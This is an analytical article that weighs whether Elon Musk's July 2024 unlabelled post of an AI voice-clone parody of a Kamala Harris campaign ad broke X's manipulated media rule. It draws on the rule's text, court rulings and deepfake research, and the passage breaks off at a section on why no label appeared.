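# Did Elon Musk's July 2024 repost of a Kamala Harris deepfake break X's rule on manipulated media?

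## What Musk posted and what X's rule said

On 26 July 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the social media platform X (formerly Twitter), posted a video that looked like a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States and the likely Democratic candidate for president. A voice that sounded like Harris's called her a "diversity hire" and made fun of President Joe Biden. Harris had never said these words. Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber known as "Mr Reagan", had produced the speech with artificial intelligence (AI) and published the video that morning, labelled as a parody. Musk's post did not include that label. X had a rule against misleading manipulated media, and over the following days journalists, campaigners and users asked whether Musk had broken it.

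A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is AI-generated speech made to sound like a particular person. The Decoder noted in its report on the Harris video that many commercial and free tools can now read any text in a chosen person's voice. Kohls's video is a deepfake mainly because a voice clone of Harris speaks over the pictures, most of which are real footage.

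### From the campaign's ad to Musk's post

The Harris campaign released its first official video, "We Choose Freedom", on 25 July, a few days after Biden ended his re-election bid. Mediaite's *Team Kamala Harris Drops Beyonce-Fueled First Ad* gives the script. Over Beyoncé's song "Freedom", Harris asks what kind of country Americans want to live in and lists the freedoms at stake, including safety from gun violence and the right to make decisions about one's own body. Between shots of rallies, the ad shows dark images of Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, and his running mate JD Vance, as well as Trump's mugshot.

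In a YouTube comment that ABC10 quotes, Kohls called the ad "clean and professional" and said that "of course" he had to produce a parody. He told Scripps News that the work took him around 12 hours and confirmed that the voice was AI. He posted the video on X at 9:23 AM on 26 July with the caption "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". Musk posted it at 7:11 PM the same day with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Both times come from *Letter to Elon Musk and X*, in which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen urged the company to remove or label the video. Those times are almost ten hours apart, but The New York Times' *Elon Musk shares manipulated Harris video, in seeming violation of X's policies* says Musk posted "eight hours later".

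Musk had endorsed Trump earlier that month, Swenson (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*.

### What the video contained

The fullest account of the video comes from Kohls's own side. In September 2024 he sued California over a new law on election deepfakes. His lawyers, Frank and Schulman (2024), transcribed the script in *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* and separated the invented lines from the real ones. The voice clone begins, "I, Kamala Harris, am your Democrat candidate for president", and says she is the candidate because Biden exposed his senility in a debate. It calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and tells viewers that any criticism of her is both sexist and racist. It says she may not know the first thing about running the country, but that this is an advantage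 in a puppet of the "deep state" (the supposed hidden government of officials), and that Biden has taught her to "carefully hide your total incompetence". The clone also says that Harris pretends to celebrate Kwanzaa and imitates Barack Obama in her speeches, and it describes her work on the causes of the border crisis as catastrophic. It ends with "You ain't seen nothing yet" and a cackle.

Between these passages Kohls placed three clips of the real Harris speaking. In the first, from a speech in Louisiana in March 2022, she repeatedly mentions "the significance of the passage of time". In the second, from a speech in July 2024, she says that she knows Trump's type. In the third, from her visit to the Korean border in September 2022, she mistakenly speaks of an American alliance with North Korea. Kohls shortened the first and third clips, marking the cuts with a swish, and introduced each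 clip with a cloned line. For instance, the fake Harris says that she likes to discuss insignificant things as if they were significant, and the real clip about the passage of time follows as an illustration.

Kohls changed the pictures less than the sound. In *【錯誤】網傳「民主黨總統提名人賀錦麗的競選影片」?*, written for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, 吳 (2024) compared the video with the campaign's ad, which lasts one minute and 19 seconds. The first ten seconds show the same images but add English captions. Kohls then cut two short passages critical of Trump, at 0:10 to 0:16 and 0:51 to 0:53 of the original, and inserted footage such as the 2022 speech. The New York Times likewise found that images of Trump and Vance had been removed and images of Biden added. Kohls kept the "Harris for President" branding. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024), which heard Kohls's suit, described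 the product as Harris "in her campaign ad with artificially altered audio".

Nothing inside the video identified it as a parody. Kohls's lawyers mention prominent on-screen text, there to help people watching on a phone, and a Harris logo at the end, but both Public Citizen and The New York Times found no disclaimer in the footage. On X the notice stood only in the caption that Kohls typed above it. (His upload to YouTube also carried that site's label for altered or synthetic content, since Google requires creators to disclose realistic material of this kind.)

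### What a viewer of Musk's post could see

Musk published a new post that contained the same video under his own words, so Kohls's caption did not appear with it. News reports called this a "repost" or "retweet", which is slightly misleading because an ordinary repost on X displays the original post, including its caption.

吳 observed that Musk's post still named "Mr Reagan" as the source of the video, and that clicking the name led to Kohls's post and its parody caption. A user who proposed a correction in X's Community Notes system on 28 July, preserved as Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024), relied on the same link and added that any viewer could easily recognise the parody anyway. Swenson was more guarded, noting that people familiar with X might know to click through but that nothing in Musk's caption directed them to. Mr Reagan's followers would have understood the tag at once,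 but people who had never heard of him would have learned only that the video came from another account unless they clicked through.

The New York Times counted 98 million views of Musk's post during the first weekend, while Engadget's *Elon Musk shared a doctored Harris campaign video on X* gave more than 119 million by early afternoon on Sunday, 28 July. The count was about 129 million around noon Eastern time on 29 July, according to Public Citizen, and Payne (2024), in *Video Is NOT Real Campaign Ad Using Kamala Harris' Voice, It's Deepfake*, recorded more than 130 million later that day. Kohls's post had 14.4 million views when Quartz compared the two, so roughly nine in ten of the combined views were of Musk's version, which lacked the word "parody". These figures are X's own counts of how often a post appeared to users, and do not measure how many different people watched the video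 or how much of it they watched. Musk had clarified by late Sunday that the video was satire, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, but his original caption had accompanied it from the start.

### The rule as it stood in July 2024

Musk's critics cited X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), the manipulated media rule for short. Twitter announced the first version in February 2020, in a post by its managers Roth and Achuthan, and began to enforce it that March. Under that version, deceptive alteration was normally enough for a label, while removal required alteration, deceptive sharing and likely harm together. The April 2023 version, issued after Musk had bought the company, added "widespread confusion on public issues" to the possible harms and contained an exception for satire that the 2020 text lacked. Swenson quoted the 2023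 version in July 2024, before X reworded the rule in 2025.

The rule opens with a prohibition. Users may not share media that are "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context" if these "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". X calls such material "misleading media". A list of conditions follows, which content must meet before X labels or removes it:

1. the media are "significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated, or fabricated", *or*
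2. they are "shared in a deceptive manner or with false context", *and*
3. they are likely to produce "widespread confusion on public issues", to affect public safety or to "cause serious harm".

Under the first condition, X considers overdubbed audio and changed subtitles that alter the meaning of a recording, and the simulation of a real person, "especially through use of artificial intelligence algorithms". Retouched photographs and corrected colours do not count, because they don't change the meaning. Under the second condition, X considers whether the setting in which a user presents the media "could result in confusion" or suggests a deliberate intent to deceive, so proof of intent is not strictly necessary. Its examples include fiction presented as fact, false information about a recording's source or authenticity, and misquotation. Commentary that makes no misleading claim about the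 media does not meet this condition.

The third condition covers physical harms, such as threats to a person's safety or mass violence, and direct harms to elections, especially voter suppression and intimidation. It also covers confusion about public issues, including "social and political stability," and X considers how soon the harm is likely to follow.

The rule doesn't make clear how its three conditions combine. An "or" joins the first to the second, an "and" joins the second to the third, and neither the punctuation nor the layout groups them. One reading is (1 or 2) and 3, so X may act only if the media are deceptively altered or deceptively shared, and are also likely to cause widespread confusion or harm. The other is 1 or (2 and 3), so deceptive alteration is enough by itself, and the likely effects matter only when the case rests on how the media were shared. The two readings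 give different results only for a deceptively altered video that is unlikely to cause widespread confusion or harm. X could label that video only on the second reading.

The second reading has some support. In formal logic "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", and Twitter's practice in 2020 was close to that reading. The Hill's *Twitter to label, remove manipulated media* reported that when journalists asked Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, about a video of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi that someone had slowed down to make her seem drunk, he said a label would be the "baseline" wherever it appeared. But the rest of the 2023 text favors the other reading. The opening prohibition applies the harm condition to every kind of misleading media, and even the passage on labels refers to media with at least "a potential" to affect safety, cause harm or spread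 confusion about a public issue. Public Citizen, which wanted the Harris video taken down and so had good reason to prefer the easier test, also treated the first two conditions as alternatives and the third as a further requirement. The better reading is therefore (1 or 2) and 3, which gives Musk's critics more to prove.

A post that appears to meet the conditions may still fall under an exception. Memes and satire are "generally not in violation", provided they do not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". The satire exception therefore depends on whether people are confused, and it does not mention captions, watermarks or other notices. This confusion differs from the kind in the third condition, because a viewer who takes a cloned voice for a real one is confused about authenticity even if the mistake does not change what they believe about a public issue.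 The word "generally" also leaves X some discretion, and the exception applies only where a post breaks no other rule.

X requires users to delete posts that commit "high-severity" violations, those with a serious risk of harm to individuals or communities. In less severe cases it may label the post or add a warning, reduce its visibility, turn off likes, replies and reposts, or link to an explanation, and it usually combines several of these. X may also lock or suspend accounts that keep sharing harmful misleading media. The New York Times wrote that misleading content "must be labeled or removed" under the policy, which overstates X's duty. The policy uses "must" to introduce the conditions that content has to meet, but uses "may" throughout the passage on labels. Deletion was rare in practice. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2024) lists 2,659 labels and four removals under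 the rule in the last three months of 2023.

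## Was the video deceptively altered, and was it deceptively shared?

Musk's critics need to establish only one of the rule's first two conditions. The alteration condition concerns the video itself, so it applies equally to Kohls's captioned post and to Musk's. The sharing condition concerns how a user presents the video, so it matters that Musk's post left out the word "parody".

### Altered, and deceptively so?

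The video fits at least two of the four factors that X lists under alteration. Kohls overdubbed the campaign's visuals with a new narration, which reversed the meaning of an ad written to promote Harris. He also used AI to simulate a real person's voice. His cuts to the visuals probably fit another factor, which covers changes to composition and sequence that distort a recording's meaning, though they would have mattered little without the new audio.

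Two specialists in AI-generated media reviewed the audio for the Associated Press, and ABC News carried their finding that AI had generated much of it. One of them, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called the voice "very good". Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole* (2024) described it as unclear whether the voice came from AI or another technique, but Kohls had already confirmed that he used AI. The method would not change the result, since the rule covers any simulation of a real person and mentions AI only as a particular concern. X's owner, X Corp., later acknowledged the use of AI in a court filing against a California law on election deepfakes. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in November 2024, states that the video uses AI to have Harris "saying things that she would never actually say".

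The dispute is over the word "deceptively". Kohls told Scripps News that it was "just a fun video" and that people who called it deceptive were looking for a way to attack Musk. In a YouTube response on 29 July, he argued that it was obviously a parody with or without a label. X Corp. wrote more cautiously that "some would reasonably consider" it satire or parody, partly because the fake Harris calls herself a "diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". On this view, the script is so absurd that viewers would know the video was fake, so Kohls altered the ad without deceiving anyone.

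Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, disagreed. In Public Citizen's letter he called Harris's voice "deceptively fabricated" and the clone indistinguishable, or nearly so, from the real one. (He was less impressed when he spoke to the Associated Press, saying that the quality "isn't great, but it's good enough".)

X does not define "deceptively", but its four factors all concern what an editor did to a recording and whether this changed its meaning. None of them mentions the editor's purpose or the audience's reaction, and intent to deceive comes up only under sharing. This suggests that the word describes the edit itself. If it described the effect on viewers, nobody could apply the condition without knowing how many people the video fooled. The satire exception also supports this reading, because X would hardly need to exempt satire if harmless satire never counted as deceptively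 altered. That argument is only suggestive, since the same list of exceptions also repeats a protection for commentary from earlier in the rule, and X may have added the satire exception just to be clear.

Kohls's defenders can fairly reply that "deceptively" must add something to "significantly". Most plausibly, it requires the alteration to be realistic. A cartoon Harris with a silly voice would change the ad's meaning just as much, but nobody could mistake it for a recording. Kohls's clone is realistic in this sense, according to both Farid and Weissman. The video therefore meets the alteration condition, and the argument that it was an obvious joke belongs under the satire exception.

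This conclusion also applies to Kohls's post. Public Citizen agreed and asked X to remove or label both versions, while most other critics blamed only Musk, because he left out the caption.

### A missing label and a laughing emoji

Alex Howard, who directed the Digital Democracy Project at the Demand Progress Education Fund, an American advocacy group, made one of the earlier complaints. On Saturday, 27 July, he posted that the video violated X's policies on synthetic media and "misleading identities". The New York Times quoted him as also asking whether X would "retroactively change them to allow violations in an election year". His post named no particular clause, and the reference to identities adds little because Musk was posting as himself. X requires parody accounts to identify themselves in their name and biography, according to Fox Business' *Newsom signs election 'deepfake' ban,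 Musk claps back*.

Weissman argued that the video also met the condition on sharing, because it combines real footage from Harris's ad with words she never spoke. That is an argument that the video was altered, and it doesn't address how anyone shared it. By that reasoning, every deepfake built on real footage would count as deceptively shared, whatever its caption. The closest support in X's rule is a factor on misquotation, but that factor refers to media "presented with" a misquotation, which more naturally describes a caption that misreports what a speaker says.

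Other critics relied on the missing label. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that Musk had "ostensibly violated" the rule by failing to disclose the AI audio and to mark the video as parody. Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct on X?* (2024) went further and stated that X allows such material if a clear disclaimer accompanies it. The rule neither requires users to disclose AI content nor guarantees that disclosure will be enough. A missing label matters on X only if it makes the context of the video misleading. Like YouTube, some other platforms do require disclosure. X Corp.'s complaint also quotes the policies of TikTok, which requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content, and Meta, which requires a label on digitally created or altered audio that sounds realistic.

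Musk's case is considerably stronger because X says it will not label or remove media that users share with "commentary or opinions that do not advance or present a misleading claim" about their context. "This is amazing", followed by a laughing emoji, is an opinion and makes no claim about who produced the video or whether Harris recorded the words. Musk's post also correctly named Mr Reagan as the source. The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI-faked video of Kamala Harris on X without disclaimer* reported that Kohls believed Musk had not even thought anyone could mistake the video for a real campaign ad. Kohls was guessing what Musk thought, and an innocent motive would not be a full defence, since the rule does not require proof of intent.

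The emoji doesn't show what Musk was laughing at, either. People who recognised the parody would have read his caption as praise for a good joke, but anyone who thought the voice was Harris's could have read it as mockery of a candidate who had just called herself a diversity hire.

Whether leaving out a label counts as giving false context depends on which part of X's rule one reads. X's examples suggest that a user has to add something, because they refer to media "presented with" false or misleading context, or to fiction that someone presents or endorses as fact. But the opening prohibition includes "out-of-context media", and a parody without the caption that identified it as parody is out of context in the ordinary sense. X also says it checks whether the context "provided alongside media" is true and factual. Musk's caption contained no facts, but a voice in the video says "I, Kamala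 Harris" under her campaign's branding. He may have made a new post instead of an ordinary repost to drop the word "parody", but he may equally have wanted to add his own comment.

Satirists routinely imitate what they mock, which weakens the critics' argument on sharing. If posting a convincing imitation without saying it was fake counted as false context, every uncaptioned parody of this kind would be deceptively shared. X also treats doubt differently under the two conditions. It says it "may not" act when it cannot reliably tell whether media have been altered, but "will not" act when it cannot reliably tell whether the context is false. Musk has a slightly stronger argument than the critics on sharing, but their case is stronger on alteration, where his caption is irrelevant.

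### What Musk said afterwards

Musk did not add the word "parody" to his post of 26 July. He made that clarification elsewhere, about two days later. ABC News reported that by late on Sunday, 28 July, he had pinned Kohls's original post to his profile and used a pun to make the point that parody is not a crime. According to the fact-checking service VERIFY, he did this later on the same day that the Harris campaign condemned the "fake, manipulated lies of Elon Musk and Donald Trump".

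The pun was almost certainly part of Musk's answer to Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. Newsom had posted a screenshot of a news story about the video with the comment "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal", and promised to sign a bill within weeks. In his reply, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk faces off with Gavin Newsom after sharing fake Kamala Harris*, Musk said he had consulted a "renowned world authority, Professor Suggon Deeznutz", an invented name that is a crude joke when read aloud, and that the professor had told him "parody is legal in America". Axios recorded a shrugging emoji at the end, and a report by the news agency AFP in the Jamaica Observer noted that the reply included the original video. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Attacks Gavin Newsom in Phallic Online Rant*, Musk then suggested that Newsom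 create an endowed chair for the professor at the University of California.

The sources differ by a day on when Newsom posted. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839*, by lawyers for Kohls and other plaintiffs (Chavez-Ochoa, Widmalm-Delphonse, Scruggs and colleagues, 2025), puts his post on 28 July, two days after Musk's. The copy of the post in The Record's *Elon Musk's X Corp. sues California over election deepfake law* is dated Monday 29 July, and The Daily Beast placed Musk's replies on that day. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a post made late on Sunday in California would be dated Monday farther east.

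Tech.co's *Elon Musk Defends Sharing Kamala Harris Deepfake*, published after the exchange, reported that Musk had neither removed the video nor changed the caption on his original post, which had 132.1 million views. In early August the post was still up, with more than 134 million views, according to Mother Jones' *Elon Musk's X Is Under Scrutiny for Disinformation Targeting Kamala Harris*. When Musk shared the video again on 17 September, the day Newsom signed new laws on election deepfakes, he did call it "this parody video" in his own text.

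### Can a later statement cure an earlier post?

Weissman argued that calling the video a parody after the fact "does not rescue it from violating the X policy". The view counts support his argument. Engadget's count for early that Sunday afternoon was already nearly nine-tenths of the total that Mother Jones gave in August, so most of the views came before the clarification. People who later saw Musk's post in their feeds also would not have seen what he had pinned to his profile unless they went there.

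The pinning may still have had some effect. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk shares deepfake ad of Kamala Harris on X* reported just over 6 million views for Kohls's labelled post and 128 million for Musk's. By the time of Quartz's comparison, Kohls's had 14.4 million and Musk's almost 130 million. If both outlets read the counters correctly, the labelled version's views more than doubled while Musk's hardly grew, as one would expect if Musk was now sending people to Kohls. But a gain of about eight million is small compared with the 128 million views Musk's post already had.

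X's rule does not require users to supply context when they post, or set a number of views after which a correction comes too late, so Weissman was stating what he thought the rule should mean rather than quoting it. But the text indirectly supports him. X assesses the context "alongside" the media, and when it labels a post, it puts the explanation on the post itself. Musk's joking reply to a governor did not appear alongside the video that people had already watched.

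Weissman went further and argued that even a parody notice in the text of a post, like Kohls's, does not stop the post from being deceptive unless the video carries one too. The rule gives less support for this. Kohls's caption accompanied the video and was true, and X says it looks for this when it considers how someone has shared media.

There is little evidence on how far a later correction undoes the false impression left by a deepfake. In *Declaration of John W. Ayers*, an expert for the plaintiffs in the California litigation disputed the state expert's claim that political deepfakes resist correction. He also reported finding no study that compared how long their effects last with those of other misinformation. He had better evidence on corrections attached to a post, citing an analysis by Renault and colleagues of about 285,000 Community Notes in which adding a note roughly halved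 reposts. Musk attached no correction to the copy that people were sharing. His later clarification could reasonably have affected X's response, since X considers how likely and how immediate any harm is, but it did not change how he had shared the video during the first two days.

### Legal in America and allowed on X

Musk's reply to Newsom was about the law, which Newsom had raised, but Howard and Public Citizen had complained about X's own rule. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments may restrict speech but leaves private companies free to set stricter terms, so a parody can be legal and still break a platform's policy. X Corp. relied on this freedom when it sued California. It listed the different policies of X, Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat and described such choices as "the right of each platform".

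A platform can require labels that a state cannot. Chavez-Ochoa and colleagues recount that a federal court in California provisionally blocked the state's disclaimer requirement for parody, reasoning that it forced satirists to convey a message they otherwise would not. The judge, Mendez (2025), later granted Kohls and his fellow plaintiffs summary judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta* against the law containing that requirement. These rulings support what Musk told Newsom about American law, but they are not relevant to whether his post complied with X's policy.

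His answer also applied only to America. Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, a professor of law and digital technologies quoted by Leiden University, said the European Union's Digital Services Act requires X to be transparent about manipulated videos like this one, but he doubted that any European regulator would enforce it in this case.

X's satire exception protects parody only if it does not seriously confuse people about what is authentic. Fox Business overlooked this exception when it wrote that X had no rules on individual posts containing parody, and Musk's reply to Newsom did not address the exception's condition.

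## Was it satire that confused few people?

Since the video was deceptively altered, Musk's repost broke the rule only if the answer to two other questions is yes. The first is whether the video was likely to cause "widespread confusion on public issues" or another harm under the third condition. The second is whether it caused "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media", which would rule out the satire exception. Both answers depend largely on what viewers believed.

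### Two thresholds for confusion

"Widespread" refers to how many people are mistaken, whereas "significant" could refer to that number or to how badly they misunderstand. The third condition also depends on what is "likely", so X could apply it within minutes of a post. The exception depends on the confusion that satire actually causes, which is easier to judge once people have reacted.

The third condition is harder for the critics to establish, partly because it concerns a different kind of confusion. A viewer who mistakes the clone for Harris is confused about authenticity. To be confused about a public issue, the viewer must also draw a false conclusion about one of the subjects X lists: health, the environment, safety, human rights and equality, immigration, or social and political stability. A candidate's competence isn't on the list. The "diversity hire" joke has some connection with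 equality, but the closest match is the line in which the clone calls Harris's work on the border crisis catastrophic. Someone who took that as a confession would be wrong about Harris's own view of immigration policy. The video doesn't fit any of the specific harms on X's list, such as threats, incitement and voter suppression.

Critics still relied on the part of the rule about widespread confusion. Public Citizen predicted such confusion in its letter, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, complained on X that the video broke this part of the rule. Her complaint appears in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), a court filing by Kohls's lawyers. Critics who wanted only a label had slightly less to prove, because X says it may label misleading media that merely "have a potential" to cause such confusion.

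X does not explain whether "widespread" means a large share of viewers or a large number of them. Musk's post had about 130 million views, so if one view in a hundred left somebody with a false belief, that would be 1.3 million mistakes but only one percent of views. The ordinary meaning of the word favours counting people. But a pure count would deny the satire exception to every sufficiently popular joke, because some people misread any satire. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839*, filed for Kohls and the satirical news site The Babylon Bee, acknowledges that many readers had taken the site's articles for news. One was Donald Trump, who retweeted a story about Twitter shutting down its entire network to slow the spread of bad news about Biden.

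Still, X's rule protects satire less than some other content. The condition about confusion also applies to animations, illustrations and cartoons, but not to commentary or to posts that rebut misinformation. Musk cannot rely on the exception for commentary, because it covers edits that "only add" commentary or reactions, and Kohls replaced the ad's narration.

### Who would have believed it?

The script gives Kohls a good case for calling the video an obvious parody. To believe it, a viewer must accept the voice as Harris's and also think that her campaign made and released an advertisement in which she insults the president she serves under and admits that she can't do the job.

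Two journalists with no sympathy for Musk reached a similar view. In Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election*, Casey Newton called Musk one of the technology world's most irresponsible actors but found it "fairly self-evident that the video is a parody". Alexios Mantzarlis, writing for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, called the video "more meme than misinformation". He doubted that anyone believed Harris had really called Biden the "ultimate Deep State puppet", or at least anyone whom a warning label would affect. Some viewers may therefore have believed the video and would have ignored a label. X's exception does not exclude such viewers, so they would count as confused.

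Hany Farid, the forensics expert, also expected most people not to believe the voice was Harris's, but he said in the report that ABC News carried that hearing the words in her voice made them "that much more powerful". Robert Weissman of Public Citizen disagreed in the same report. He was "certain that most people looking at it don't assume it's a joke", because the script repeats themes that Harris's opponents had already attached to her.

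In his letter to X, Weissman added that the more exaggerated lines come later in the video, when fewer people are watching than in the first 15 seconds. This is a reasonable point about online video in general, but it only partly fits this script. The sentences about Biden's senility and the "diversity hire" total 29 words, or about 12 seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. Viewers who left early would have missed the "deep state" and the final cackle, but many would have heard the central joke. Those who left before that joke had heard very little that could confuse them about a public issue.

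Newton's article supports Weissman's side better than Weissman's own argument does. Newton grouped the Harris video with a popular joke that JD Vance's memoir described him having sex with a couch, and called both "self-evidently false". But he quoted Olivia Craighead of The Cut, who wrote that "so many people believed" the couch story "without question". So a joke that is obvious to a journalist who covers the internet can still fool a lot of people.

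None of these five people had data on viewers, and all of them knew the video was fake when they gave their opinions. Kohls wrote the jokes, Weissman campaigns for AI regulation, and Farid is an expert in whether a recording is synthetic, not in how the public hears it. A video that fooled a third of its viewers would surely have caused significant confusion, so Musk would not be cleared even if Farid was right about "most people", and Weissman claimed more than he needed to.

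### The same video before two courts

Judges in Minnesota considered a closely related question when Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's version of the video, challenged the state's restrictions on election deepfakes. The law defines a deepfake as material "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows something the person depicted really said or did.

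In the lawsuit, the two sides swapped their usual arguments. To have the right to sue, the plaintiffs had to show that the law arguably applied to them, so Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argued for Kohls that the cloned voice was realistic enough to pass for Harris's. Minnesota's officials, who wanted the case dismissed, replied that no reasonable person would believe the video, even without a parody label. Both sides had tactical reasons for their positions, so neither statement is strong evidence of how viewers understood the video. But it is awkward for Kohls that he told reporters the parody was obvious without a label, then relied in court on the claim that people could mistake the voice for the real one.

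In the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), Judge Laura Provinzino concluded that no reasonable person would be deceived by Kohls's own upload, which had "PARODY" in its title and a notice about digital editing. She called Franson's unlabelled copy "a closer call" and found that a reasonable person could take it for real. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026), Colloton agreed, noting "no evidence" that Kohls's deepfakes were "clearly unrealistic".

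These rulings are the most careful outside judgments of the unlabelled video, and they count against the claim that the label made no difference. They don't show that Musk's post broke X's rule. The courts were deciding who could sue, which required only an arguable case, and the "reasonable person" standard doesn't measure how many real people were fooled. Their evidence was also thin. Both courts relied on public figures such as Klobuchar and Newsom having found the video realistic, but those critics feared it would deceive other people and had not been deceived themselves.

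Provinzino also reasoned that implausible words may become "significantly more persuasive" in a deepfake than in speech or writing. Researchers have tested that idea and found little support for it.

### What experiments on deepfakes found

No published survey or experiment appears to have used the Harris video. The available studies used other politicians and other scripts, so they are only indirect evidence of how viewers might have reacted to it.

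An early experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick, published in 2020, resembles what Musk did. It used a video in which AI makes Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump, before the ending reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. About 2,000 people in Britain watched either the full video or a version without the ending. Ayers, the plaintiffs' expert in the California litigation, cited the study because it did not find that the deepfake deceived people. However, cutting the reveal left more viewers unsure whether Obama had said the words. The difference between being deceived and being unsure matters under X's rule because the exception refers to "confusion", and a person who cannot tell whether a recording is real is confused about its authenticity.

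Later work found much more outright deception. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger compared deepfakes with the same kind of misinformation in other formats. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Participants saw a news feed similar to Facebook's, which for some included an invented scandal about the Democratic politician Elizabeth Warren. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw it as video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text.

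Ayers described this result as negative, since the deepfake was no more deceptive than older formats. This fairly answers the claim that deepfakes are uniquely dangerous, but X's rule does not require a video to be more deceptive than a headline. A fake that misleads four viewers in ten causes significant confusion by ordinary standards. The audio result is perhaps the most relevant, because Kohls changed the sound far more than the pictures.

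Barari and colleagues' second experiment is more helpful to Musk. The same participants watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the fakes. Only 21% correctly identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% spotted one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. Kohls's script is much closer to the resignation than to the tax plan. But the researchers had told participants to look for fakes, a warning nobody scrolling past Musk's post had, and 11% still missed the most sensational one.

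Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, avoided this problem by asking people to write down their thoughts. Their 601 participants watched a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi in which she either called for the parties to come closer together, attacked her own side or praised her opponents. People who distrusted the moderate version mostly thought Pelosi was insincere, which means they accepted that she had said the words. The two implausible versions also led viewers to question the footage itself. This supports Kohls's argument, since Harris mocking herself and Biden is at least as implausible as Pelosi attacking the Democrats.

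A deepfake can also do damage without confusing anyone. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American version made Pelosi appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and it harmed her reputation even among viewers who realised it was fake. Farid's remark about the power of Harris's voice points to the same effect. X's rule hardly covers this kind of harm, because the satire exception and the relevant part of the third condition both depend on confusion.

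There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, which an Israeli news presenter had posted on X in March 2024 as a genuine conversation. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most people who rejected the recording did so because it clashed with their politics or they distrusted the source. Some believed the recording but disputed what the presenter said about it. A similar analysis of the replies to Musk's post would be more informative than more expert opinion, although commenters are not typical of viewers.

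Partisanship probably also mattered for the Harris video. Christopher Lucas, one of Barari's co-authors, said people are more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflects poorly on their own party. The share of viewers who believed the clone would therefore depend on who saw Musk's post, which X's view counts do not show.

On this evidence, most people who watched with some attention probably recognised a joke, and a minority probably did not. With an audience of this size, even a small minority could amount to significant confusion about authenticity, so the satire exception may not protect Musk. His better defence is the third condition, because there is very little evidence that the video was likely to leave many people with false beliefs about immigration or any other issue on X's list.

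### The 2025 wording

X later rewrote the rule and moved it into a broader policy, *Authenticity*, dated April 2025. The new text did not apply to a July 2024 post, but it would change the analysis considerably.

| | April 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered media | Covered if "significantly and deceptively altered" | Covered only if also "shared as authentic" |
| Deceptive sharing | Can apply to any media | Applies only to media that are "not manipulated" |
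| Effect on viewers | "likely to result in widespread confusion" | "can result in widespread confusion" |
| Satire | Generally allowed without "significant confusion" about authenticity | Not mentioned; sharing "in non-deceptive ways" is allowed |

Under the new wording, Kohls's own post would not break the rule, because he captioned it as a parody and so did not share it as authentic. That wording separates his post from Musk's, as most critics did in 2024.

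Musk's case would depend almost entirely on the words "shared as authentic", which raise the dispute over his missing label again. His side of that dispute is slightly stronger, because the phrase more naturally describes what a user does than what a user leaves out. If he lost that argument, he would have a weaker defense under the rest of the rule than before, because critics would have to show only that the video "can" cause widespread confusion, and he could no longer appeal to an exception for satire.

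The rule's focus has also moved from the audience to the person who posts. Under the 2023 text, a clearly captioned parody could lose its protection if it confused enough people. The 2025 text allows it if the user shared it in a non-deceptive way, however many viewers misunderstood it. X does not explain whether "non-deceptive" refers to the user's intention or the impression the post gives.

X Corp. described the change differently in a report to the state of California dated 1 April 2025. State law required the report to include a "complete and detailed description" of changes to the company's terms. X Corp. wrote that it had combined its existing guidelines "without removing or changing any current policy language". A marked-up comparison of the old and new policies, in an appendix to the report, contradicts that claim. The satire exception appears only in the old text, and "shared as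 authentic" appears only in the new. The new policy's list of penalties also has nothing equivalent to the old passage on labelling misleading media.

The company may have meant that the rule still covered the same conduct. It made that claim about its illegal goods policy in the next entry of the report, saying that an update "did not change the scope of the policy" but simplified the language. Even that claim would have been doubtful for manipulated media, given the new requirement and the lower threshold for confusion. Anyone who read only the summary would have concluded that X's satire exception was still in force.

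## Why no label appeared, and what that showed about X policing itself

Musk's post received neither a label from X's staff under the manipulated media rule nor a Community Note from X's users. A Community Note is a correction that appears beneath a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

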